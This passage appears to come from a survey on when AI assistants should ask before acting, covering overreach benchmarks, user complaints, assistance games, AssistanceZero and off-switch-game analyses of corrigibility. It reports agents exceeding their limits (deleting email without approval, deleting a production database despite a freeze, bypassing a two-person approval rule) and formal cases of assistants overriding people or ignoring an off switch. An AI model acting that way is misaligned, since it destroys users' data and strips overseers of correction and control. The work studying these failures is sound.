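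That last result makes some sense if developers have trained their models to resist attacks but have thought less about what an ordinary user would object to.

Agents contacted the user before finishing in 32% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may still not be the cause, since whatever makes an agent ask in a particular task could also make it more careful there. Even if asking accounts for the whole difference, an agent that asked in every run would still overreach in about 14% of them, so the questions agents ask now are at best a partial remedy.

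### What users complain about

Tests built around known problems can't show how often those problems come up in practice. Users' accounts at least come from real use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out posts about an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. This yielded 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

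Three of these categories bear directly on when to ask:

| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Took on work outside the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without needed confirmation | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

The percentages are shares of reported failures, so the first row doesn't mean that agents exceed the task 7.5% of the time, or that this has happened to 7.5% of users.

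The reports don't show that agents should ask far more often, even though the first two rows together have almost ten times as many reports as the third. People choose what to post about, and they are probably more likely to post about a deleted folder than an unnecessary question. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, needless asking was among the failures considered least serious. If people mostly post about serious failures, needless asking will be under-reported.

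Overreach may also be under-reported, but for a different reason. Users will notice a needless question, but they may never discover that an agent changed a file it shouldn't have. The survey respondents expected the most serious failures, including acting without needed confirmation, to be the hardest to notice.

The survey also shows that the number of reports is a poor guide to how common a failure is. Participants read short descriptions of failures and said which ones they had experienced. Across the 23 categories, the share who had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Excessive flattery and apology made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. The survey is limited too, since only 14 to 17 people rated each category and nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering.

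The posts show that both mistakes happen outside the laboratory and that some users mind them enough to write about them. One user of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot complained, in the researchers' paraphrase, that a human colleague would have paused to ask.

### When better inference would have helped

An assistant can understand its user and still do something they never wanted. It may have lost a clear instruction, or had permission to do far more than the job required. Unlike misreading the user's intention, these are not failures of inference, and a better behavioural model would do little to prevent them.

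Devices were misreading people's intentions long before language models. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), Rayoung Yang and Mark Newman interviewed 23 people who lived with the Nest, a thermostat that learns a heating schedule from the changes people make to the temperature. Ten of them also took part in a three-week diary study. People liked the device overall, but it couldn't detect the reasons for their behavior. Someone who turns up the heating because a visitor is cold may not want a warmer house every Tuesday, but the thermostat registers the same turn of the dial in either case. Some participants found ways to work around the device.

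The agent that posted code on a forum may have made the same kind of mistake, if it took "consult the forum" to include posting there. An agent with a better idea of what programmers usually mean would have judged that reading unlikely, or at least asked first.

An agent can also go wrong by losing an instruction that was clear. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had started deleting her email even though she had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval. By her account, the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and the instruction to wait was lost in the process. The remedy is to store such instructions where condensing the conversation can't remove them.

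It isn't always possible to tell what went wrong when an assistant acts against a user's instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, after the founder had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent later reported that it had deleted the database without permission, and it mentioned the freeze. The instruction was clear, and the agent could still refer to it afterwards. But this doesn't show whether the freeze played any part in the agent's reasoning when it acted, because a language model's later explanation isn't good evidence of what caused its behaviour.

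Public records often don't settle such questions. Wang and colleagues drew their incidents from two public databases, and they note that the exchange between the person and the agent is among the least consistently recorded parts of an entry. The 19.2% figure from the benchmark of overreach can't be used as a rate of failed inference, because it combines misread intentions with cases where a planted message misled the agent about what it was allowed to do.

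Broad permissions make any of these mistakes more damaging. In 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a bug with the elevated access of the engineer who had assigned it. Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Better inference about what the engineer wanted might have helped. But if Kiro's access had not let it bypass the rule, a second person would have had to approve the change that caused the outage, whatever Kiro had inferred.

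## Planning to help without knowing the goal: assistance games

Most of the agents in these tests guessed what the user meant, and a few asked. An assistant can also take a step that helps whichever guess is right. If a colleague is late for a meeting and you don't know whether it's on the third floor or the fourth, you can still hold the lift. An assistance game is a mathematical model for working out when such steps are worth taking.

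### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by listing its parts:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

| Part | Meaning | At the snack tray |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players can see | Which snacks are available and who has what |
| A^H and A^R | Actions open to the person and to the assistant | Taking a snack, fetching a snack |
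| T | Probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | The café may run out of fruit |
| Θ | Possible values of the hidden parameter θ | Prefers doughnuts, prefers fruit |
| R | The reward both players receive, which depends on θ | 1 if the person gets the snack they prefer, 0 if not |
| P₀ | The prior over θ and the starting state | Even odds |
| γ | The discount factor | How much tomorrow's snack counts today |

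The game starts with a random draw from the prior. The person sees θ and the assistant doesn't. At each step both see the state, choose an action and see what the other did. A pair of policies, π_H for the person and π_R for the assistant, then has an expected total reward of

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

The assistant's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, and learning about θ only makes the assistant better at doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that adopts whatever reward function it infers. Such a robot might correctly infer from someone's morning routine that they want coffee, and then try to get coffee for itself.

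Two years earlier, Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model, the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant helps someone reach a goal it can't see. Their model treats the person as part of the assistant's environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, who may behave differently because the assistant is watching.

In one example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items in any mix. The assistant then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, which are worth slightly more than staples. An assistant that expects people to act this way learns only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person makes one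 of each instead, they give up 0.04, but they gain 3.2 if the assistant infers that the two items are worth about the same and makes 50 of each.

When both play as well as possible, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. If every θ is equally likely, this adds only about 0.27 to an average total of 69, because most people have a clear favourite. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaving as if nobody is watching is not always the best way to teach an assistant, even one that expects this. They conclude that designers should expect users to depart from that behaviour.

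### Planning while still learning

A designer can't choose the person's policy, so a common approach is to fix a model of the person's behaviour and look for the assistant's best response to it. In 2020, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed that this turns the game into a planning problem for a single agent. Once the person's policy is fixed, the probability of each action they might take depends only on the state and θ, so the assistant can treat those actions like any other random event in its environment. It can see everything except θ, which never changes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) builds on Shah and colleagues' result.

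This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The assistant updates its posterior over θ each time the person acts, then chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward, accounting for what it will learn along the way.

An assistant that first learns a reward function and then optimises it does not plan for what it could learn later. Suppose the assistant at the snack tray assigns a 73% probability to the person wanting doughnuts and has to set off now. The bakery sells only doughnuts. The café sells both snacks but is further away, which reduces the reward by 0.1. The person may message their order while the assistant is out.

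| Where the assistant goes | Expected value if a message will come | Expected value if no message will come |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Café | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The assistant that has finished learning goes to the bakery in both cases, since doughnuts are the better choice given what it knows now. The assistant that solves the POMDP goes to the café if it expects a message. Shah and colleagues argue that combining learning and acting in this way lets an assistant satisfy people's preferences better. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies games where the assistant is certain to learn the true reward function later. Until then, the best plan balances earning reward now against staying able to pursue many different reward functions.

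Finding the best pair of policies is much harder than finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce this problem to a POMDP too, and show that the assistant needs to remember only the current state and its posterior over θ. But each move in that POMDP must specify what the person would do under every value of θ. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, there are nearly 10 million such plans for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows θ. This made it possible to solve larger games, in which the person taught through their actions and the robot interpreted those actions as teaching.

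### Sharing control of a robot arm

Some disabled people use a joystick to steer a robotic arm. This is slow because the joystick moves the arm in only two directions at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. The arm could move partly on its own if its software could identify what the user was reaching for.

Most earlier systems predicted the user's goal and helped only when they were confident enough. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on a plate with several bites of food. The system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to help, and it helped for only 31% of the time.

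Their own method acts on the whole posterior. For each goal g, the system calculates the cost Q_g still to come if the arm makes movement a, given the arm's position x and the user's joystick input u. It then averages over the goals, using their current probabilities b(g):

$$Q(b,u,a)=\sum_{g} b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

The arm makes the movement with the lowest average cost, which the system recalculates 50 times a second. While the fork is far from the plate, moving forward and turning the fork the right way up help with every bite. Users said this early help was the most useful, because it covered the slowest part of the task. If the arm is directly between two objects, no movement helps with both, and the arm does little until the user steers towards one.

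The researchers compared the two methods on two tasks, picking up objects and spearing bites of food. In both, users reached their goals faster and with less joystick input when the arm acted on the whole posterior. They preferred this method for spearing food, but had no clear preference when picking up objects, which was the simpler task. An earlier paper, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), also found the method faster, but users gave it mixed ratings because some felt they were giving up control for speed.

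In a third task, a person and a robot worked on the same set of boxes, one wrapping and the other stamping. People spent less time waiting and less time in collision with the robot when it planned for several possible goals. The results for total time were mixed, because a robot that commits to one goal can use faster motion-planning software.

The averaging formula is a shortcut, used because solving the full POMDP would take too long. It assumes that the assistant will learn the goal immediately after its next move. On the snack errand, an assistant using this shortcut would go to the café even if no message was coming. It would also never spend a move asking what the person wants, because the formula assumes the answer is about to arrive anyway. The shortcut suits a joystick because the user keeps steering, and each input is new evidence about the goal.

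Shared control also makes it easy to count evidence twice. If the arm moves towards the nearest bite because that bite seems to be the likely goal, and the system then treats the movement as the user's choice, it will become more confident even though the user has done nothing. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating the posterior only on the user's joystick inputs.

Acting on the whole posterior can work worse than pursuing a single goal sampled from it. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares the two in puzzles with doors, keys and gems. Averaging over goals kept both likely goals reachable when the quickest route to one would have cut off the other. But in one puzzle the system inferred the wrong goal, and the averaging assistant failed while the sampling assistant sometimes helped by luck.

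### When no action can correct the robot

An assistant can follow Bayes' rule and still leave a person with no way to make themselves understood. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns placing toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1.

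The robot reads actions literally, which means that it interprets them as the actions of someone building alone. A perfectly rational solo builder who wants the wide shape always places the next block at the side. One who wants the tall shape could start with either block, so the model gives each a probability of one half. If b is the prior probability of the wide shape, then after the person places a block at the side, the posterior is

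$$P(\text{wide}\mid\text{side})=\frac{b\times 1}{b\times 1+(1-b)\times\frac12}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This posterior is an upper bound, because it would be lower if the robot assumed a less reliable builder. With b = 0.25, the bound is 0.4. The robot builds the wide shape only if it assigns that shape a probability above one half, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have put one at the side, and the result would again be tall. The person therefore can't get the wide shape whatever they do, and the same is true for any prior below one third.

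The person in this small game can't speak, remove a block or take another turn, though in most real settings they could do at least one of these. But the literal robot's arithmetic is correct. The person has given the clearest evidence they can, and under the robot's model it isn't clear enough.

### Reading actions as signals

A pragmatic robot instead assumes that the person chose their action partly to tell it something. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in steps. They imagine a person who knows that the robot is literal and slightly unreliable, and works out what each action would lead to. With b = 0.25 and a β of 1 for the literal robot, the expected rewards are:

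| What the person wants | They place a block at the side | They place a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape does better placing a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape does better placing it on top, because a block at the side might make the robot think they want the wide one. If people reason this way, the block's position always shows which shape they want. A robot that expects this reasoning becomes certain after one block, whatever its prior, which removes the ceiling.

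The two actions differ in value only because the imagined robot is unreliable. A perfectly reliable literal robot would build the tall shape whatever the person did. Both actions would then be worth 0 to someone who wants the wide shape and 2 to someone who wants the tall one, so neither action could signal which shape the person wants.

The pragmatic robot also has to assume that people reliably choose the better action. If it assumes a β of 1, as in the snack tray example, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape only to 0.40, so the robot still builds the tall one. The probability rises to 0.55 if it assumes a β of 2, and to 0.86 with a β of 5.

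Real people may not reason about the robot. Suppose a quarter of them want the wide shape. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is wrong for that 25%. If everyone sends the right signal, a fully confident pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone. But if everyone builds as if they were alone, half of those who want the tall shape will start at the side, and the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape for them, or 37.5% of all people. The pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes than the literal one only if more than a third of the people who want the tall shape deliberately signal it.

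In reply to this kind of worry, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even when its model of them is wrong, because it responds more to what they do. They call such a robot corrigible, meaning that a person can correct it. They have a point, because anyone who learns what the signals mean can always get the shape they want from the pragmatic robot, while someone who wants the wide shape can't get it from the literal robot however well they understand it. But their tests involved no human participants, so they don't show how many people would learn the signals.

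Their solution is also exact only for games in which each goal has its own signal and the person loses no value by sending it. The office supplies game fails the second condition, because the person with θ = 0.52 had to give up a little value to signal. In games that meet both conditions, the calculation takes no longer than planning for a goal the robot already knows.

### AssistanceZero

The examples so far have had few possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person builds a house in an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, following a plan that the assistant can't see. Each position in the grid can hold one of ten block types, including air. This gives more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Every correct placement or removal is worth 1, and every incorrect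 one −1.

The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so the clearest signal from training was to stop placing them. The reward also varied with the simulated person's actions, which made it hard to tell what the assistant had contributed.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves, and it works as follows:

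1. A neural network takes in the history of the game and estimates the probability of each block type at each position in the finished house. These estimates serve as the posterior. The network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates future reward.
2. The program simulates one of the assistant's possible actions together with a likely action by the person, and works out what the world would look like afterwards.
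3. It scores the assistant's action by averaging over the posterior. A block with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
4. It repeats this to build up a tree of possible futures, spending more of its search on the actions that score well. The assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.
5. Training then compares the network's estimates with the real house, the person's real actions and the reward earned, and moves its suggestions towards the actions that the search preferred. The improved network plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

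Laidlaw and colleagues tested the result in 1,000 games on houses that weren't in the training set, with a simulated person who imitated recorded human play.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | None |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The assistant performed just as well when it chose actions directly from the trained network, without searching during the game, so its advantage over PPO came from how it learned rather than from extra computation during the test.

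For an assistant to help real people, the simulated person it trains with has to behave like them. The researchers compared eight behavioural models with recordings of five people building houses. After three minutes, real people had finished 25% of the house, while a model trained to maximise reward, with some noise, had finished 79%. A model that only imitated people was slower than real people, probably because its small errors added up. The best match combined imitation with planning and had finished 26% after three minutes. Assistants trained with reward-maximising models generally helped the least when the researchers paired them with the other simulated people.

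Sixteen people then tried an AssistanceZero assistant trained with the combined model. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and once with an expert human player, in random order. They did not know which helper they had. Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert.

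Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the other extra blocks. Nobody had programmed this response. Breaking one block is strong evidence of how high the person wants the wall, so the other blocks above that height are probably mistakes too.

Still, the participants were copying a plan they could see, so they knew the one right answer. Someone designing their own house might change their mind while building it. The study also didn't include an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method Laidlaw and colleagues hope assistance games will one day replace. They judged that it didn't fit the game well enough for a fair comparison.

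### A guarantee for learning together

AssistanceZero works well in one game but has no guarantee of working in others. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for a simpler game that repeats over T rounds. In each round the person sees their current preference and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the resulting reward. The person and assistant start with no agreement about what the person's actions mean, so they have to develop one as they play.

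The researchers compare what the pair earns with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They call the difference assistance regret:

$$\text{regret}=\alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_H,\pi_A)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)}\big)$$

Here r_t is the reward in round t, and α is the share of the best possible total reward that the pair aims for. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning rules for both players with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of the best total.

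They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computational problem that most experts believe are different turn out to be the same. The problem is hard because there are so many pairs of policies, about 30 billion with ten preferences and five actions for each player. Guaranteeing even 63% is possible because useful responses have diminishing returns. If one of the person's actions already gets them a doughnut, a second action that also gets them one adds little. The limit applies to the worst case, and a pair playing an easier game could do much better.

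Learning may also be slow. Ignoring logarithmic factors, total regret over T rounds grows as T^{3/4}, so halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that lets the person spell out a new policy for the assistant through a series of actions, total regret grows as √T, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

The guarantee holds only if the person follows an algorithm that calculates good policies for the pair and rarely switches between them, while the assistant adapts quickly. The assistant also has to see how much reward each round brought. An assistant at a real snack tray sees someone eat a doughnut, but not how much good it did them. Preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant did earlier. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover people who come to like doughnuts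 because the assistant keeps bringing them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are basic limits on learning if preferences can respond in this way.

### What still depends on the prior and the behavioural model

An exact solution to an assistance game is the best plan for the person described in the model. How well it works for a real person depends partly on the prior. In the block game, the prior determined whether the literal robot would ever build the wide shape. The Minecraft assistant's prior was learned from a collection of houses, so the assistant would probably be much less useful to someone building a ship.

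The behavioural model matters at least as much. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar game, where one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask about the task, and less reason to make a bad answer look good. But it would learn to interpret people from a language model's imitation of them, and would practise only on tasks that somebody could write down in advance.

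Planning under uncertainty also can't replace a missing assumption about which choices are mistakes. Suppose the assistant gives even odds to H1, the doughnut lover, and H3, the fruit lover who gives in to temptation. Fetching either snack has an expected value of 0.5. Bringing both and letting the person choose does no better, because under either hypothesis the person takes the doughnut 73% of the time. That is worth 0.73 to the doughnut lover and 0.27 to the fruit lover, which again averages 0.5, before counting the effort of carrying two snacks. Keeping options open helps only if the person's later choice is a good guide to what they want. The trip to the café relied on this too, because it was worthwhile only if the message named the snack the person really preferred.

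## When uncertainty makes an assistant accept correction, and when it does not

Suppose the assistant is about to sign a six-month contract for doughnuts, and the person tells it to stop. If it were sure the contract was right, it would have a reason to ignore them, because it can't sign anything once it's switched off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty can remove this reason. An assistant that doesn't know whether the person wants the contract can treat "stop" as evidence that they don't.

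### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, and the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it (worth U) or switch the assistant off (worth 0).

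A person who never errs allows the action whenever U is above zero and stops it whenever U is below zero. Proposing is therefore worth max(U, 0), whatever U turns out to be. An assistant that doesn't ask has to pick one option for every case, and the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)\;\ge\;0$$

The gain can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than the average of U or less than 0. The gain is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

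Suppose the contract is worth 10 if the person prefers doughnuts and −10 if they prefer fruit, and the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to doughnuts being preferred. Signing at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Proposing the contract first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person blocks every bad contract.

The gain from asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. If the hotel's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. In the second case, asking would be the worse choice if the interruption reduced the value to the user by even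 one point.

### People who make mistakes

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever snack they prefer. If p is the probability that they prefer doughnuts, proposing the contract is worth

$$10\,p(1-e)-10\,(1-p)\,e=10(p-e)$$

and signing at once is worth 10(2p − 1). When p is at least 0.5, the assistant therefore defers only while e is at most 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that signing would be a mistake, the assistant defers only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it thinks it is itself.

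| Probability of doughnuts | Sign at once | Propose, no errors | Propose, 5% errors | Propose, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 6.9 |

When the assistant is 99% confident, an error rate of 5% is enough to make it override the person, whether or not its confidence is justified. The assistant that became 99.9994% sure of the wrong snack after 20 days would override anyone who errs more than about once in 163,000 decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people sometimes err, an assistant will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and finds that this holds under several models of human error. The table shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

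People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the Boltzmann model allows for this. With β = 1, a person would answer wrongly about once in 22,000 times about a contract worth 10 or −10, but 27% of the time about a snack worth 1 or −1. For the snack, the assistant therefore has a reason to ask only while p is below 73%. Seeing the person choose a doughnut once raises p to 73%. After two such choices, the odds are 7.4 to 1 in favour of doughnuts, and a "no" would only lower them to 2.7 to 1. The assistant would still think a doughnut was the better choice, so it has no reason to wait for the answer.

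An assistant is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and show that the assistant needs only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. Their formulas imply that proposing beats acting at once when

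$$P(\text{bad})\times\text{harm}\times P(\text{veto}\mid\text{bad})\;>\;P(\text{good})\times\text{benefit}\times P(\text{veto}\mid\text{good})$$

The left side is the harm that vetoes prevent, and the right side is the benefit lost when the person vetoes something good. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass someone who often vetoes good proposals. It never has that reason with someone who approves everything, although that person also isn't protected from harmful proposals.

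High stakes can make the assistant defer again. With p at 0.99 and a 5% error rate, it goes back to proposing if the person's loss from a wrong contract rises from 10 to more than about 52. But this helps only if the assistant knows how bad the mistake would be, and an assistant with a wrong model of the person may not.

An assistant also has no reason to defer if it thinks the person's answer is unrelated to what is good for them. If a fruit lover who gives in to temptation would approve the doughnut contract as often as a real doughnut lover, a veto carries no information about which one the person is. Proposing the contract then means sometimes acting and sometimes being switched off, which on average can't be better than the better of those two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a veto to lightning striking the off switch.

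Neth points out that an assistant can mishear even a person who never errs. In his second hotel case, asking stops being worthwhile if the assistant mishears more than about 1.2% of answers. In the first, where the assistant is less sure, asking is worthwhile even if it mishears up to about 31%.

Neth also questions whether an assistant would always want free information. The usual proof assumes that the assistant maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. A designer might prefer an assistant that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such an assistant can have a reason not to ask, because the answer might mislead it. Exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and an assistant that allows for any chance of updating wrongly will refuse free information in some situations. These arguments show that an assistant can refuse free information, but not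 that it would do so often.

Designers can't solve all these problems by making assistants as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait, but too much made it less useful. The loss was larger when the assistant had more actions to choose from, since an assistant that knows too little about a person can't tell which action to propose.

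### Obeying an order or inferring the reason for it

An assistant that always obeyed would carry out all of a person's mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such an assistant with a robot that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot infers from the orders so far how much weight the person gives to each feature of an action.

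If the robot's model is right, then in every round, acting on its posterior is provably at least as good on average as blind obedience. The best robot behaves exactly like the obedient one only if the person never errs. Any advantage must come from disobeying, and in the long run the robot follows only the orders that are best for the person. The robot eventually gains more from people who make more mistakes, though it also takes longer to learn what they want.

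In simulations where the robot's model left out features the person cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient, and it still reached the full advantage in the end.

The client who hates flying shows why missing features are harmful. Suppose their travel assistant considers only price and journey time, and assumes that nobody wants to pay more or travel for longer. The client orders a train that is slower and more expensive than the flight. Under those assumptions, no weighting of price and time makes the train the better choice, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake and books the flight, however many times the client orders the train.

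Milli and colleagues found that a less sophisticated robot can be safer here. It ignores its prior and adopts whichever preference best explains the orders so far. It therefore follows a person's first order if at least one preference it can consider would make that order the best one. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, it also behaves the same if it has the wrong value of β.

This suggests a test in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would have refused many of them, its model probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, the test helped robots whose models lacked features and did not hinder the others.

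### Errors the assistant can't see

The test catches an error only if the person's orders look surprising. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. The person always orders the good one. The robot predicts these orders perfectly and passes the test, but it does the bad action every time, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

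Carey's main example is a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the rest. In 10% of cases the robot's reward function has a sign error, so it values the risky action at 2 for the first group and 54 for the second. Both values are higher than the safe action's 1, so nothing the robot learns about the person can make it choose the safe action. In 5% of all cases it takes the risky action with someone who loses 50. These losses average 2.5 across all cases, which is more than the person can gain in the other cases, whatever orders they give.

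Adding an off button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot calculates an expected reward of at least 2 for carrying on and 0 for stopping, so it carries on. The proof that deference never lowers the expected reward doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the reward function and prior are correct.

Careful testing might well find a mistake as crude as a sign error. But Carey argues that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar trouble, and those are much harder to check. People want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, so a switch that works only when the prior and the reward function are right has a serious weakness.

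### When the assistant knows something the person doesn't

So far the person has known everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't know the version, but it can see whether the code for the job is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the values below, and not running it is worth 0.

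| Version | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the assistant shares their goals, the best plan can be for the assistant to act without asking some of the time.

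If the assistant could say which code it had, asking every time would be worth 2, the maximum possible. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions. An assistant can therefore always defer to a person who knows more than it does, but it never needs to defer when it knows more, which they point out may often be the case for very capable systems.

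A partial fix, such as showing the person more information, can make the assistant defer less. In a version with three operating systems, the best assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. In other examples, letting the assistant send slightly more information also makes it defer less.

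Skipping the question is good for the person in these games because the assistant has the payoffs right. An assistant with the wrong payoffs might skip it too, and a person who can't see what the assistant sees would have trouble telling which kind of assistant they have.

### The problem of fully updated deference

In the basic off-switch game, the assistant can learn only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could change the result, because the assistant might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the contract example with p = 0.6 and a 5% error rate, signing at once is worth 2 and proposing is worth 5.5. Finding out the truth some other way and then deciding alone is worth 6, minus any value lost in finding out. If that loss is below 0.5, the assistant does better by learning from the person and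 deciding alone than by obeying them.

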